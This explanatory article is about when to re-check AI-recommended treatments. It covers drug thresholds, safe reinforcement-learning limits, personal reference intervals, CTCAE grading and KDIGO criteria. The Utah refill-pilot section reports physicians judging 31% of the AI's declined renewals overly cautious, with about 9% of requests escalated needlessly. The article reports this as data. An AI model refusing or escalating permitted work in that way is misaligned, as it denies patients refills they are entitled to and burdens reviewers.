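| Heparin (prevents clots) | An immune reaction destroys platelets and causes clots | Platelets below 100,000 per microlitre, or a new clot: stop. A fall of more than half, typically 5 to 10 days after starting, raises strong suspicion | US label for the first; the 4Ts score, a bedside checklist, for the second |
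| Metformin (diabetes) | Failing kidneys let it build up, with a risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid | Estimated filtration rate below 45 mL/min/1.73 m²: reassess. Below 30: stop | US label |
| Lisinopril (blood pressure) | Potassium rises | 6.0 mmol/L or more: stop | NICE, England's guideline body, on chronic kidney disease |

Most of these numbers are thresholds for stopping the drug. A re-check triggered at the same number would come when the patient is already in danger, so a hospital that wants time to reconsider the treatment needs an earlier trigger. The heparin row has the same problem as the woman's creatinine, because platelets can fall by more than half, from 380,000 to 180,000, and the laboratory will still report the result as normal.

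A drug's list of triggers may be incomplete, so a hospital should also keep a few general triggers, set high enough to be rare: a NEWS2 total of 5, a SOFA rise of 2 points, or a critical value. Any of these would prompt a re-check of all the patient's AI-recommended treatments, while the drug's own list would catch smaller changes earlier.

### Safety limits in AI treatment research

Researchers who train AI systems to choose treatments have to write such limits as formulas. An early example involves the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give in sepsis. In a 2022 safety study, Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, each a dose that would be dangerous for a patient in a particular condition. On past records, the system chose hazardous doses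 less often than the doctors had for three of the hazards, with no clear difference for the fourth. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty for the hazards.

Later work sets limits on the patient's measurements. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain why a general score such as SOFA is not enough. A system rewarded for lowering SOFA may lower it overall and still take the patient through an unsafe state.

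*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated patients, defines the limits in two ways. For sepsis, it counts how many of three criteria a patient meets at a decision point: lactate of 4.0 mmol/L or more, oxygen saturation of 88% or less, and a vasopressor dose at or above a set maximum. Lactate builds up when tissues get too little oxygen. For patients with dangerously low blood pressure, it uses graded penalties that are zero on the safe side of each threshold.

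| Measurement | Penalty starts | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, mmol/L | above 2.0 | min(2, (lactate − 2.0) / 2.0) | 3.0 gives 0.5 |
| Urine output, mL/kg/h | below 0.5 | min(1, 1.5 × (0.5 − output) / 0.5) | 0.3 gives 0.6 |
| Arterial oxygen pressure, mmHg | below 60 | min(1, (60 − pressure) / 60) | 40 gives 0.33 |
| Mean arterial pressure, mmHg | above 85 | min(2, (pressure − 85) / 10) | 90 gives 0.5 |

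The blood pressure penalty guards against too much vasopressor. Low pressure lowers the reward, which is highest between 65 and 80 mmHg and falls on either side. During training, the algorithm must keep the expected sum of the four penalties at or below 0.8.

These formulas would make poor triggers. An arterial oxygen pressure of 40 mmHg is life-threatening, yet it scores lower than a lactate of 3.0. Low oxygen alone would reach a score of 0.8 only at 12 mmHg, far below what a person can survive. And because the limit applies to an expected value, a good hour can offset a bad one. Results for ten simulated patients with low blood pressure show how an average can mislead. Under one policy, trained on the whole population with fixed intervals between decisions, their mean arterial pressure averaged 78 mmHg, inside the target range, but it was at or above 65 mmHg only 52.7% of the time.

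*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, uses a very different limit, counting a patient with sepsis as safe while lactate stays below 8.5 mmol/L. Its best method, which also chose when to check the patient again, stayed within that limit in all 500 simulated runs, counting from a set time after the start. The same algorithm with evenly spaced checks did so in 0.6% of runs. All the runs used a simulator of a single patient. Average lactate under the best method was 6.2 mmol/L, which the sepsis benchmark would count as a violation. "100% safe" therefore depends heavily on the chosen limit, and a hospital buying such a system should ask for the limits first.

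The more useful idea in that work is its treatment of the time between checks. The researchers show that a limit can hold continuously, with high probability, even if the system tests it only at intervals, provided that the test is stricter than the limit. In simplified form, the condition is:

*value now + the most it is likely to rise before the next check ≤ limit*

The longer the interval between checks, the larger the margin has to be. Their experiments used one fixed margin because a varying one made training unstable. In the lisinopril row, to use invented numbers, a potassium limit of 6.0 might mean a trigger at 5.7 for a patient whose blood is tested every day and at 5.3 for one tested once a month.

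### Care plans as formal rules

Another approach starts from the care plan that doctors have already written. Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, propose that a hospital robot check a patient against her clinical pathway, the schedule of drugs, measurements and targets for her condition. Their example is a patient with high blood pressure who takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00. The pathway becomes three rules:

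- At every scheduled measurement, systolic pressure is between 110 and 140 mmHg.
- After every pill, pressure falls at some point between one and three hours later.
- Every 24 hours contain five measurements and two pills.

The researchers write the first two rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measurements over time. The second is □(pill → ◇[1 h, 3 h] pressure falls), where □ means "always" and ◇ means "at least once in this window". "No response to treatment" therefore means that pressure does not fall between one and three hours after a pill. The third rule covers missing data.

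Each alert names the broken rule and gives a number for severity and another for confidence. Naming the rule helps the reviewer start in the right place. In an invented example, a reading of 152 mmHg at 08:55 breaks the first rule by 12 mmHg, with a confidence of 0.94. At 15:00 a measurement stops after nine seconds, and because the cuff's own software has gone inactive, the system reports a device fault rather than a problem with the patient.

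In the example, the 07:00 pill has until 10:00 to work, so at 08:55 the second rule cannot yet have failed, but the first rule has already raised an alert. Someone would have to decide whether a high reading during the waiting period counts. The system exists only as a design, and the researchers say it needs studies with real devices, patients and clinicians before anyone uses it.

### Three hard cases

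A man with a usual creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL starts lisinopril, his blood pressure falls, and a week later his creatinine is 1.5. That is enough to set off a re-check trigger of 0.3 above baseline. But lisinopril relaxes the vessels that drain the kidney's filters, which lowers the pressure inside them, so a modest rise is expected. NICE advises doctors to leave the dose alone if creatinine has risen by less than 30%, and his has risen by 25%, so the alert is a false alarm for the lisinopril. If he is also taking vancomycin, that dose does need a re-check, because his kidneys may be clearing less of the drug whatever the reason. A single trigger for all his treatments would therefore be wrong for one of them. The acceptable limit should go into the record when lisinopril is started ("creatinine up to 1.5 is acceptable"), because it is easy to explain away a real kidney injury afterwards.

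Suppose the second patient gets better. Her fever settles, and the laboratory finds a bacterium that a safer antibiotic would kill. Every warning score improves and none of the danger triggers fires, yet the vancomycin now exposes her kidneys to a risk she no longer needs to take. Triggers therefore have to cover improvement too. Qu and Färber include recovery among the changes that begin a new entry, and the blood pressure penalty in *MedGym* rises when treatment has pushed the pressure too high. For an antibiotic, the trigger could be a culture result or a planned stop date, whichever comes first.

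In the third case, the change is not recorded. The woman takes her own ibuprofen for a headache, and it reduces the blood flow to her kidneys. Or she notices ringing in her ears, a possible effect of vancomycin, and does not think to mention it. No formula can detect these changes, so someone has to ask her. Staff and family also need a way to request a re-check because they are worried, without having to cite a measurement. In England, Martha's Rule gives patients and families a similar right to ask for an urgent review by a separate critical-care team.

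### What sends a refill to a physician in Utah

The third case is the normal situation in care at home. Utah's pilot with Doctronic, in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, is a rare example of written escalation rules for this situation. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the system to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it, but not to start or change a treatment. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the system must pass the case to a physician if the patient reports concerning symptoms, if it detects a possible drug interaction, or if another safety flag is raised. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits manager.

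"Concerning symptoms" is vague, and in May the state proposed something more exact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) ties its triggers to individual drugs. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the system would ask about:

- bleeding, such as unusual bruising or blood in the urine;
- neurological signs that could mean bleeding in the brain;
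- newly started drugs that add to the risk, such as aspirin or ibuprofen-type painkillers;
- recent or planned invasive procedures.

A "yes" to any of the fixed questions would send the request to a physician. This partly answers Goodman and Morgan's objection, because the system would not have to recognise a difficult case itself, though the patient would still have to answer correctly.

The memorandum adds scheduled checks. Patients on those three drugs would see a physician and have their kidney function reassessed at about day 90, then have a physician review twice a year. Current laboratory results would have to be on file before any release. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, the system would need a basic blood panel within 30 days of the first refill. The office also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed from the list.

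There was more disagreement over whether the system should have to see the patient's medical record. Without it, Doctronic relies on a pharmacy fill record, which shows what the patient collected. The office said such a record can miss falling kidney function, low blood pressure, a pregnancy, an allergic reaction after one dose, or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. One of its examples is a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in a patient on an antidepressant. The office conceded that such changes matter most in long-term treatment.

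The memorandum nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their records or accept a free video visit, and let them decline. By one estimate it cited, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut many of them out. Skipping medication also does harm, and pharmacists in most states already give emergency refills based on the fill record alone. The memorandum argued less convincingly that the pilot had already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, since it also calls for laboratory results before the system renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or chlorthalidone, all of which were on the pilot's list.

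Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined the other 28%, and physicians called 31% of those decisions overly cautious. By their judgment, about 9% of all requests were escalated unnecessarily, and the escalations had a positive predictive value of 69%. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

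The figures provide little evidence about missed triggers, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI system had gathered. If a patient did not mention that she was pregnant, the system and the reviewer would both have approved her lisinopril. About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is also weak evidence, because someone has to connect a harm to the refill before anyone can report it.

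In April, the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. Utah continued it but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). In October, August AI began a second refill pilot, which screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second phase, the company will check 10% of cases. Most of the other renewals will be based on the patient's answers and the fill record, unless the system or a pharmacist refers the case to a physician.

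## How large a change in a laboratory result is abnormal for this patient

Doctors and laboratories use "abnormal" in at least four senses. A trigger such as "re-check the vancomycin if creatinine is abnormal" would fire in only one of these senses for the woman's result of 0.90 mg/dL, up from her usual 0.60.

### Four senses of "abnormal"

| Sense | Limit for her creatinine, mg/dL | Is 0.90 abnormal? |
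|---|---|---|
| Outside the reference interval | Below 0.59 or above 1.04 (Mayo Clinic's typical range for women) | No |
| Past a critical value | Above 6.0 (CRMC's laboratory) | No |
| Above a multiple of the upper limit of normal, the top of the reference interval | Above 1.56, if the multiple is 1.5 | No |
| Significantly different from her own earlier results | Above about 0.69, given an earlier 0.60 | Yes |

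A reference interval is most useful to a doctor who knows nothing about the patient's past. Drug trials use multiples of the upper limit so that results from laboratories with different ranges can be compared. Neither the interval nor the multiple measures how much a result has changed in one person.

For creatinine, the first and last senses differ greatly. *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals* (Røys, Viste and colleagues, 2025) used weekly samples from 30 healthy adults. Each person's creatinine varied by about 4.4% around a typical value, and the typical values varied by about 16% from person to person (both figures are standard deviations as a percentage of the mean). Dividing the first figure by the second gives the index of individuality, here about 0.28. *Medium-term biological variation of sodium, potassium and chloride in whole blood* (Sufrate-Vergara,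 Moreno-Parro and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that a patient's earlier results are the better guide when the index is below 0.6, and that the population's interval is good enough when it is above 1.4. The woman's creatinine could rise by 73% before it passed 1.04.

Many laboratories already run a delta check, which compares a result with the patient's previous one, partly to catch mislabelled samples and faulty instruments. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, cite a survey in which 78% of laboratories ran one for creatinine. At their hospital in Ankara, 15% of the 8,171 creatinine results from one week were above the reference interval and 2% were critical. After leaving out dialysis patients and extreme values, they could compare 5,484 results with an earlier one, and 17% of those differed from it by more than 19%. They don't report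 how many results were abnormal in more than one of these ways. The comparison was possible for 88% of inpatient results but only 58% of outpatient results, so a trigger based on change would work better on a ward than in a clinic.

### The reference change value

The 19% limit is a reference change value, the smallest difference between two results that measurement error and normal fluctuation are unlikely to explain.

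1. A single result scatters around the patient's true typical value for two reasons. The instrument is imprecise (CVa, 2.5% in Ankara), and creatinine itself fluctuates from day to day (CVi, 4.7%). Independent sources of scatter add as squares, so the total is √(2.5² + 4.7²), or 5.3%.
2. The earlier result has the same scatter as the new one. The difference between them therefore scatters by √2 × 5.3%, or 7.5%.
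3. The laboratory chooses how often it will tolerate a false alarm. In a stable patient, 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, and 99% lie within 2.58. This multiplier is called Z.
4. Multiplying the scatter by Z gives the limit.

*reference change value = 1.41 × Z × √(CVa² + CVi²)*

For creatinine, the threshold for an abnormal change is about 15% at 95% confidence and 19% at 99%. Yilmaz and colleagues chose 99% to reduce false alarms. A re-check trigger based on kidney function needs to respond only to rises in creatinine, so it could use a one-sided 95% limit (Z = 1.645), which would be about 12%.

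The confidence level controls only false alarms. If the patient's creatinine has truly risen by 15%, the measured rise will exceed the 15% limit only about half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the measured rise as to increase it. With a true rise of 25%, the measured rise would exceed the 15% limit in roughly nine cases out of ten and the 19% limit in about three out of four. A hospital that sets a higher limit to spare its staff false alarms will miss more real changes.

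The limit also depends on the analyser's measurement error. *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* (Ahmad Ridzuan, Zamre and colleagues, 2026) used 22 months of routine quality-control data from 29 primary care laboratories in Malaysia and reported limits of 14–16% for creatinine at 95% confidence, close to the figure for Ankara. But the typical measurement error was larger at the lower of two test concentrations, 3.5% against 2.7%, and at that concentration a tenth of the analysers had errors above 6.1%. With an error of 6.1%, the formula gives a limit of about 21%. The woman's values are low, and the choice of analyser matters most for patients like her.

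The larger uncertainty is in CVi, which usually comes from healthy volunteers. Yilmaz and colleagues cite a study that calculated a limit of 25.3% from nearly two years of patients' own results, and Ahmad Ridzuan and colleagues cite another that found 27.4%. Limits taken from patients are probably higher partly because some of the patients really were getting better or worse. They may also be more realistic for a hospital, where meals, fluids and sampling times vary more than they do in a study. A 27% rise from the earlier 0.60 would be 0.76, so the woman's 0.90 exceeds all of these limits.

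No single percentage works for every test. The Malaysian limit was also 14% for glucose, but it was 55% for triglycerides, a blood fat that varies widely within one person. A rule triggered by any 20% change would fire constantly for triglycerides and miss some real changes in glucose.

### Why a rise of 0.3 mg/dL can be noise

The vancomycin trigger uses the international criterion for acute kidney injury, which includes a rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. Because the scatter in creatinine grows roughly in proportion to its level, that rise is large relative to the scatter in a patient with low creatinine but small in a patient with high creatinine. The table assumes that the 7.5% scatter from the derivation applies at every level.

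| Usual creatinine, mg/dL | A rise of 0.3 as a percentage | Chance that noise alone produces it between two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | Practically none |
| 1.2 | 25% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| 2.0 | 15% | About 1 in 40 |
| 3.0 | 10% | About 1 in 11 |

A patient with a usual creatinine of 3.0 already has serious chronic kidney disease. If the hospital tests his blood every day, he will eventually meet the criterion for acute kidney injury without having one. Even a real rise of 0.3 would mean less for him than for a patient with a lower creatinine. Once creatinine has settled at a new level, kidney filtration is roughly proportional to its inverse, so a rise from 3.0 to 3.3 means he has lost about 9% of his filtration, while a rise from 0.60 to 0.90 means a loss of about a third.

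One remedy is to require both a rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL and a rise of at least 15%. His trigger would then fire at 3.45 mg/dL instead of 3.3. But a change within the noise may still be real, and the formula doesn't account for what else is known about the patient. A 10% rise is more worrying if he has sepsis and is on his third day of vancomycin than if he is at a routine visit. In the first case, repeating the test a few hours later would be an easy way to check whether the rise is real.

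For patients with a low usual value, the kidney-injury criterion can instead miss a change that is probably real. The woman's creatinine could reach 0.89 without meeting the criterion, although anything above 0.69 is already unlikely to be noise. A hospital that wants earlier warning could set her trigger between those two values, for example at 0.75, which is a 25% rise.

### A personal interval from a few earlier results

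A comparison with one earlier result depends on whether that result happened to be high or low that day. This matters most when the earlier result was far from the population average. A very low result is probably low partly by chance, so the next one will tend to be a little closer to average even if the patient is stable. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean, and the usual reference change value does not correct for it.

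Røys and colleagues adapted the parametric empirical Bayes method, which cancer researchers published in 2003. It combines the patient's own results with population figures, giving the patient's results more weight as they accumulate. "Empirical" means that the population figures come from data instead of prior judgement. Suppose the woman has four earlier creatinine results averaging 0.60, all from times when she was well.

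The first step is to estimate the population's mean, its standard deviation and B₁, the share of the total variation that comes from lasting differences between people. The researchers took the first creatinine result of each of 115,632 patients, used an algorithm to pick out the bulk of results that looked healthy, and calculated the mean and standard deviation from those. They then measured how the later result varied with the earlier one in 457,784 pairs of successive results taken more than 24 hours apart. The slope of that relationship is B₁. For creatinine it was 0.92, so a patient whose result is 10 units above the average will tend to be 9.2 units above it next time.

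**Step 2: estimate her typical value.** The method pulls her average slightly towards the population's. The weight on her own results, Bₙ, depends on their number, n:

*Bₙ = nB₁ / (nB₁ + 1 − B₁)*

*estimate = population mean + Bₙ × (her mean − population mean)*

With four results, Bₙ is 3.68 / 3.76, or 0.98. The population mean is 0.83, so the estimate moves from 0.600 to about 0.604.

**Step 3: set the limits.** The next result should fall within

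*estimate ± Z × √(1 − B₁Bₙ) × population standard deviation*

The square root here is 0.32, so her interval is about a third as wide as the population's. The calculation uses a transformed scale, similar to a logarithm, because creatinine results have a long upper tail. Converting back to mg/dL gives an interval of 0.53 to 0.69.

| Earlier results averaging 0.60 | Weight on her own results | 95% interval for the next result, mg/dL |
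|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54–1.26 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.52–0.73 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.53–0.69 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.53–0.68 |

With no earlier results, the method returns the population interval, which is wider than Mayo Clinic's because it covers men and women together. One earlier result removes most of the width, and results after the fourth narrow the interval little further. The population interval contains 0.90, but the personal interval based on even one earlier result does not. With four earlier results, 0.90 is nearly six standard deviations above the estimate, and the limit is about two.

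The researchers also derived population figures from the 30 healthy volunteers instead of from routine results, which gives the woman an interval of 0.54 to 0.68. The simple reference change value puts the upper limit at 0.69, so the more complex method makes almost no difference for creatinine. It is more useful for tests whose results vary widely within one person. For the hormone 17-hydroxyprogesterone, the usual change limits flagged 12.4% of pairs of results from healthy men, and the new method with routine population figures flagged 5.3%.

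### How often the personal intervals flag healthy people

A 95% interval should flag about 5% of results from healthy people. Røys and colleagues checked this on the volunteers' weekly samples, and the table gives the share of results that each interval flagged. The hormone rows cover men only.

| Test | Population interval, routine data | Personal interval, routine data | Personal interval, volunteer data |
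|---|---|---|---|
| Albumin | 4.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| Creatinine | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Phosphate | 5.4% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| Cortisone | 7.1% | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| Cortisol | 3.9% | 3.1% | 16.4% |
| 17-hydroxyprogesterone | 0.0% | 5.5% | 9.4% |

The personal intervals based on routine data mostly flagged less than the target 5% of results. The rate for albumin was 0.3%, which suggests that its interval is too wide. The researchers suspect that routine samples vary more than samples from a carefully run study. A hospital using intervals this wide would have few false alarms but might miss some real changes.

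The volunteer figures come closer to 5% for most tests, but the researchers tested them on the same people who had supplied them, which makes the figures look more accurate than they are. Even so, the method fails for cortisol. It assumes that everyone's results fluctuate by the same percentage, but the researchers had to leave out seven of 14 men before the rest were similar enough. The method could easily flag a patient repeatedly if their cortisol is unusually variable.

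All the volunteers were healthy, so the study measured only false alarms and can't show how many sick patients the intervals would detect. The evidence for patients on a ward is indirect. The researchers cite cancer screening, where intervals of this kind have detected tumours earlier than fixed cut-offs, and they want larger clinical studies before laboratories adopt the method.

Personal intervals also spread their false alarms more evenly across patients, an advantage the percentages don't reflect. A population interval keeps flagging the same healthy people because their typical values lie near or beyond its edge. A man whose phosphate is always slightly high would set off a population-based trigger at every blood test. With personal intervals, staff are less likely to learn to ignore alerts for a particular patient.

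### How stable a person's typical values are

All of this assumes that each person has a stable typical value. The best evidence comes from the complete blood count, a routine test of red cells, white cells and platelets. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Brody Foy and colleagues followed thousands of patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and found that each healthy adult's counts fluctuate around stable personal values, which they call setpoints. The combination of nine setpoints distinguished a typical healthy adult from 98% of other healthy adults, and the differences lasted for at least 20 years. When it announced the study, Harvard Medical School suggested that personal reference points could help doctors diagnose disease while patients still appear healthy.

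The study also linked deviations to a higher risk of death, according to Røys and colleagues. This is an association in past records, and nobody has shown that acting on such a deviation helps the patient. For deciding when to re-check a treatment, the stability of a patient's results over time matters more than their link to death. Because of that stability, a healthy platelet count from three years ago can still be a useful comparison when a patient starts heparin today, even if the hospital has no recent result.

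Healthy adults have setpoints, but a sick patient may not. Pregnancy lowers creatinine, chronic kidney disease raises it over the years, and a long stay in bed reduces the muscle that produces it. Røys and colleagues recommend comparing a result with only the previous one when a gradual shift is likely, because an average over many years would lag behind the shift.

### When illness changes the yardstick

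A healthy person's limits for potassium can fit dialysis patients badly. Failing kidneys cannot clear potassium properly, so it builds up between dialysis sessions. Sufrate-Vergara and colleagues took weekly blood samples for 12 weeks from 18 stable dialysis patients and 26 healthy volunteers in Madrid. They drew the patients' blood just before the middle session of each week.

| | Dialysis patients | Healthy volunteers |
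|---|---|---|
| Median potassium, mmol/L | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Normal fluctuation within a person (CVi) | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Measurement error (CVa) | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Reference change value at 95% | 21% | 15% |

The last row applies the formula to the researchers' figures. Their laboratory's reference interval is 3.5 to 4.5 mmol/L. Most of the dialysis patients were above it at all or nearly all of their visits, and only three stayed inside it throughout. Doctors considered every patient in the group stable, but a trigger of "potassium above the reference interval" would fire almost every week for a typical one.

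The change limit is also higher for dialysis patients (21%) than for healthy volunteers (15%). If a dialysis patient's potassium rises from its usual 4.8 to 5.6, the change is within the patients' limit but would count as significant under the volunteers'. The 21% is uncertain, because a second statistical method that excluded more outlying results gave 27% for the dialysis patients and 14% for the volunteers. The patients also differed so much from one another that the researchers advise against using the group's average fluctuation for potassium. Some patients need a wider limit than 21% and others a narrower one.

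The difference may not be entirely due to kidney disease. The patients had a median age of 78 and were mostly men, while the volunteers had a median age of 35 and were mostly women. The analyser also could not detect damaged red cells, which leak potassium into the sample and raise the reading.

A wide change limit can miss a dangerous potassium level. Even a fluctuation that is normal for a dialysis patient can be harmful, because the heart responds to the level whether or not it is typical of him. A rise from 5.0 to 6.0 is 20%, which is within his limit, yet many laboratories start phoning the ward at about 6.0. He needs two triggers for potassium, one for a change that is large for him and one for a level that is dangerous for anyone. A drug that raises potassium, such as lisinopril, needs a re-check if either is met.

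### Toxicity grades in cancer trials

Cancer trials face the same problem and need rules that thousands of staff can apply. They grade side effects with the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, which runs from grade 1 (mild) through grade 3 (severe) and grade 4 (life-threatening) to grade 5 (death). The scale also helps trial designers decide when to change a dose, according to the National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Updated Version of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events*. A protocol that tells doctors to hold a drug at grade 3 in effect makes that grade a trigger.

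The institute published version 6 in July 2025, partly to grade patients whose laboratory values were already abnormal before treatment. The change is clearest for alanine aminotransferase (ALT), an enzyme that leaks into the blood from damaged liver cells. *CTCAE v6.0* (Dennis and Fawcett, 2026) compares the two versions. In the table, ULN is the upper limit of normal and "baseline" is the value before treatment.

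| Grade | Baseline normal, both versions | Baseline above normal, version 5 | Baseline above normal, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above ULN, up to 3 × ULN | 1.5–3 × baseline | 1–1.5 × baseline |
| 2 | Above 3, up to 5 × ULN | Above 3, up to 5 × baseline | Above 1.5, up to 2 × baseline |
| 3 | Above 5, up to 20 × ULN | Above 5, up to 20 × baseline | Above 2, up to 4 × baseline, if baseline is no more than 5 × ULN |
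| 4 | Above 20 × ULN | Above 20 × baseline | Above 4 × baseline |

A patient with cancer in the liver has a baseline ALT of 120 U/L, above the upper limit of normal of 55 U/L. Her ALT rises to 250 U/L, 2.08 times her baseline. Version 5 of the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) classifies this rise as grade 1, a mild finding that needs no treatment, while version 6 classifies the same rise as grade 3, a severe one.

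*CTCAE v.6* (Ness, 2025), a set of training slides for trial staff, presents the new rules as more patient-specific because they reflect each person's baseline. Version 5 also used the baseline when it was abnormal, but its multiples were too large to mean much. A patient with a baseline ALT of 280 could reach 840, about 15 times the upper limit of normal, and still be at grade 1. Version 6 corrects this with smaller multiples, but they apply only to patients who start above normal, which creates a sharp step at the upper limit.

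Suppose three patients each reach an ALT of 250. The first started at 30, which is normal, so her result is graded against the upper limit of normal. It is 4.5 times that limit, which is grade 2, even though her ALT has risen more than eightfold. The second started at 55, also normal, and is also at grade 2. The third started at 56, just above normal, so his result is graded against his baseline. It is 4.46 times that baseline, which is grade 4. A one-unit difference in baseline changed the result by two grades, although the instrument can't reliably measure a difference that small. Ahmad Ridzuan and colleagues found typical measurement errors of 2.6% to 3.8% for ALT, which at 55 is between one and two units.

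Noise also affects the lowest grade. For a patient with a raised baseline, grade 1 in version 6 starts at the baseline value. If her ALT varies around a baseline of 120 and nothing is wrong, about half of her tests will be grade 1.

Version 6 also leaves some results without a grade. Dennis and Fawcett give the example of a patient with an upper limit of 55, a baseline of 280 and an ALT of 840. The result is three times her baseline, which should be grade 3. But grade 3 applies only to baselines up to five times the upper limit, or 275, and hers is slightly higher. Grade 2 ends at twice her baseline and grade 4 starts above four times it, so any result above 560 and up to 1,120 has no grade. The rules for a second liver enzyme, aspartate aminotransferase (AST), have the same gap. Dennis and Fawcett concede that a value of 840 may be impossible in practice, and they suspect that the phrase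 "up to 5 x ULN" is a mistake. In software that assigns grades automatically, an ungraded result can look the same as a harmless one.

The institute issued an erratum with a few corrections in January 2026, but it apparently did not fix the problem. Dennis and Fawcett mention the erratum and still report the problem, and the phrase was still in the institute's *Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE) v6.0* (2025) in February. It may stay there for some time, because the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE v6.0 Implementation FAQs* (2025) said that version 6 would not change again and deferred comments to version 7, which the institute expects between 2027 and 2030. Until then, a trial team could write its own rule for such patients into the protocol.

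The two versions will also be in use side by side for years. The institute's existing trials will stay on version 5 until they end, while new ones will move to version 6 once the software for recording side effects is ready. An AI system that reads "hold at grade 3" in a protocol needs to check which version the protocol uses, because that determines whether an ALT of 250 calls for a hold.

For creatinine, CTCAE version 6 instead relies less on the patient's baseline. Version 5 gave at least grade 2 to anyone whose creatinine rose above 1.5 times baseline. Version 6 makes that comparison only for patients whose baseline is below the reference interval, and grades everyone else by the upper limit of normal. When a result fits two grades, the higher one counts, according to the National Cancer Institute's *CTCAE and Adverse Event Reporting*.

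The woman on vancomycin has a usual creatinine of 0.60, just above the lower limit of Mayo Clinic's range (0.59), so she has no grade under version 6 until her creatinine passes 1.04. If her usual value were 0.58, her 0.90 would be 1.55 times baseline and therefore grade 2.

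## Which earlier result serves as the baseline

A reviewer can compare the woman's 14:00 creatinine of 0.90 mg/dL with two earlier values. Comparing it with her usual baseline of 0.60 shows whether she is ill. Comparing it with the recommendation-time value, from 08:00, shows whether anything has changed since the AI system chose the dose. People easily confuse the two earlier values because they are nearly the same in a patient who was well that morning.

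### Why one reference point is not enough

Suppose her creatinine had already reached 0.90 by 08:00 and the afternoon result was 0.93. A rise of 3% is noise, so a trigger based only on the change since the recommendation would not fire. Yet her creatinine is 55% above its usual level, and the system may have chosen a dose for healthy kidneys because the laboratory reported 0.90 as normal.

The patient's usual value fails as a baseline when the result was already abnormal at the time of the recommendation. Suppose a man with a usual creatinine of 1.0 has an acute kidney injury, and at 08:00 his creatinine is 2.0, so the AI system recommends a reduced dose of vancomycin. If his next result is also 2.0, a trigger tied to his usual value fires although the dose is still right, and it fires again at every test until he recovers. Two days later his creatinine is down to 1.2 and the trigger stops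 firing, but his kidneys now clear the drug faster and the reduced dose is probably too low for his infection. A trigger tied to the 08:00 result would have detected the 40% fall and prompted a re-check.

### The KDIGO criteria

Most rules for comparing creatinine results come from the 2012 guideline of Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes (KDIGO), the international body that writes kidney guidelines. A patient has acute kidney injury if at least one of these is true:

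- creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL or more within 48 hours;
- creatinine rises to at least 1.5 times baseline, and doctors know or presume that this happened within the past 7 days;
- urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for 6 hours.

The guideline also grades severity. *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* (2026) lists the three stages, and a patient needs to meet only one of the criteria listed for a stage.

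| Stage | Creatinine | Urine output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–1.9 times baseline, or up by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours | Below 0.5 mL/kg/h for 6–12 hours |
| 2 | 2.0–2.9 times baseline | Below 0.5 mL/kg/h for 12 hours or more |
| 3 | 3.0 times baseline or more, or a rise to 4.0 mg/dL, or the start of dialysis | Below 0.3 mL/kg/h for 24 hours or more, or no urine for 12 hours |

At 0.90, the woman is at exactly 1.5 times her usual 0.60, which puts her in stage 1. She would reach stage 2 at 1.2 and stage 3 at 1.8.

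These numbers are still in force. KDIGO released a new version for public review in 2026 and extended the comment deadline to 11 May (KDIGO, 2026). In late October, Soliman, Soliman and colleagues (2026), in *Acute‑on‑chronic kidney disease (AoCKD)*, still described it as a draft. The draft adds signs of structural kidney damage to the definition. The creatinine thresholds look unchanged, since the staging table in Mahmoud, Erwi and Alfageeh (2026), *Acute Kidney Injury in the Intensive Care Unit*, which cites both the 2012 guideline and the draft, gives the same figures.

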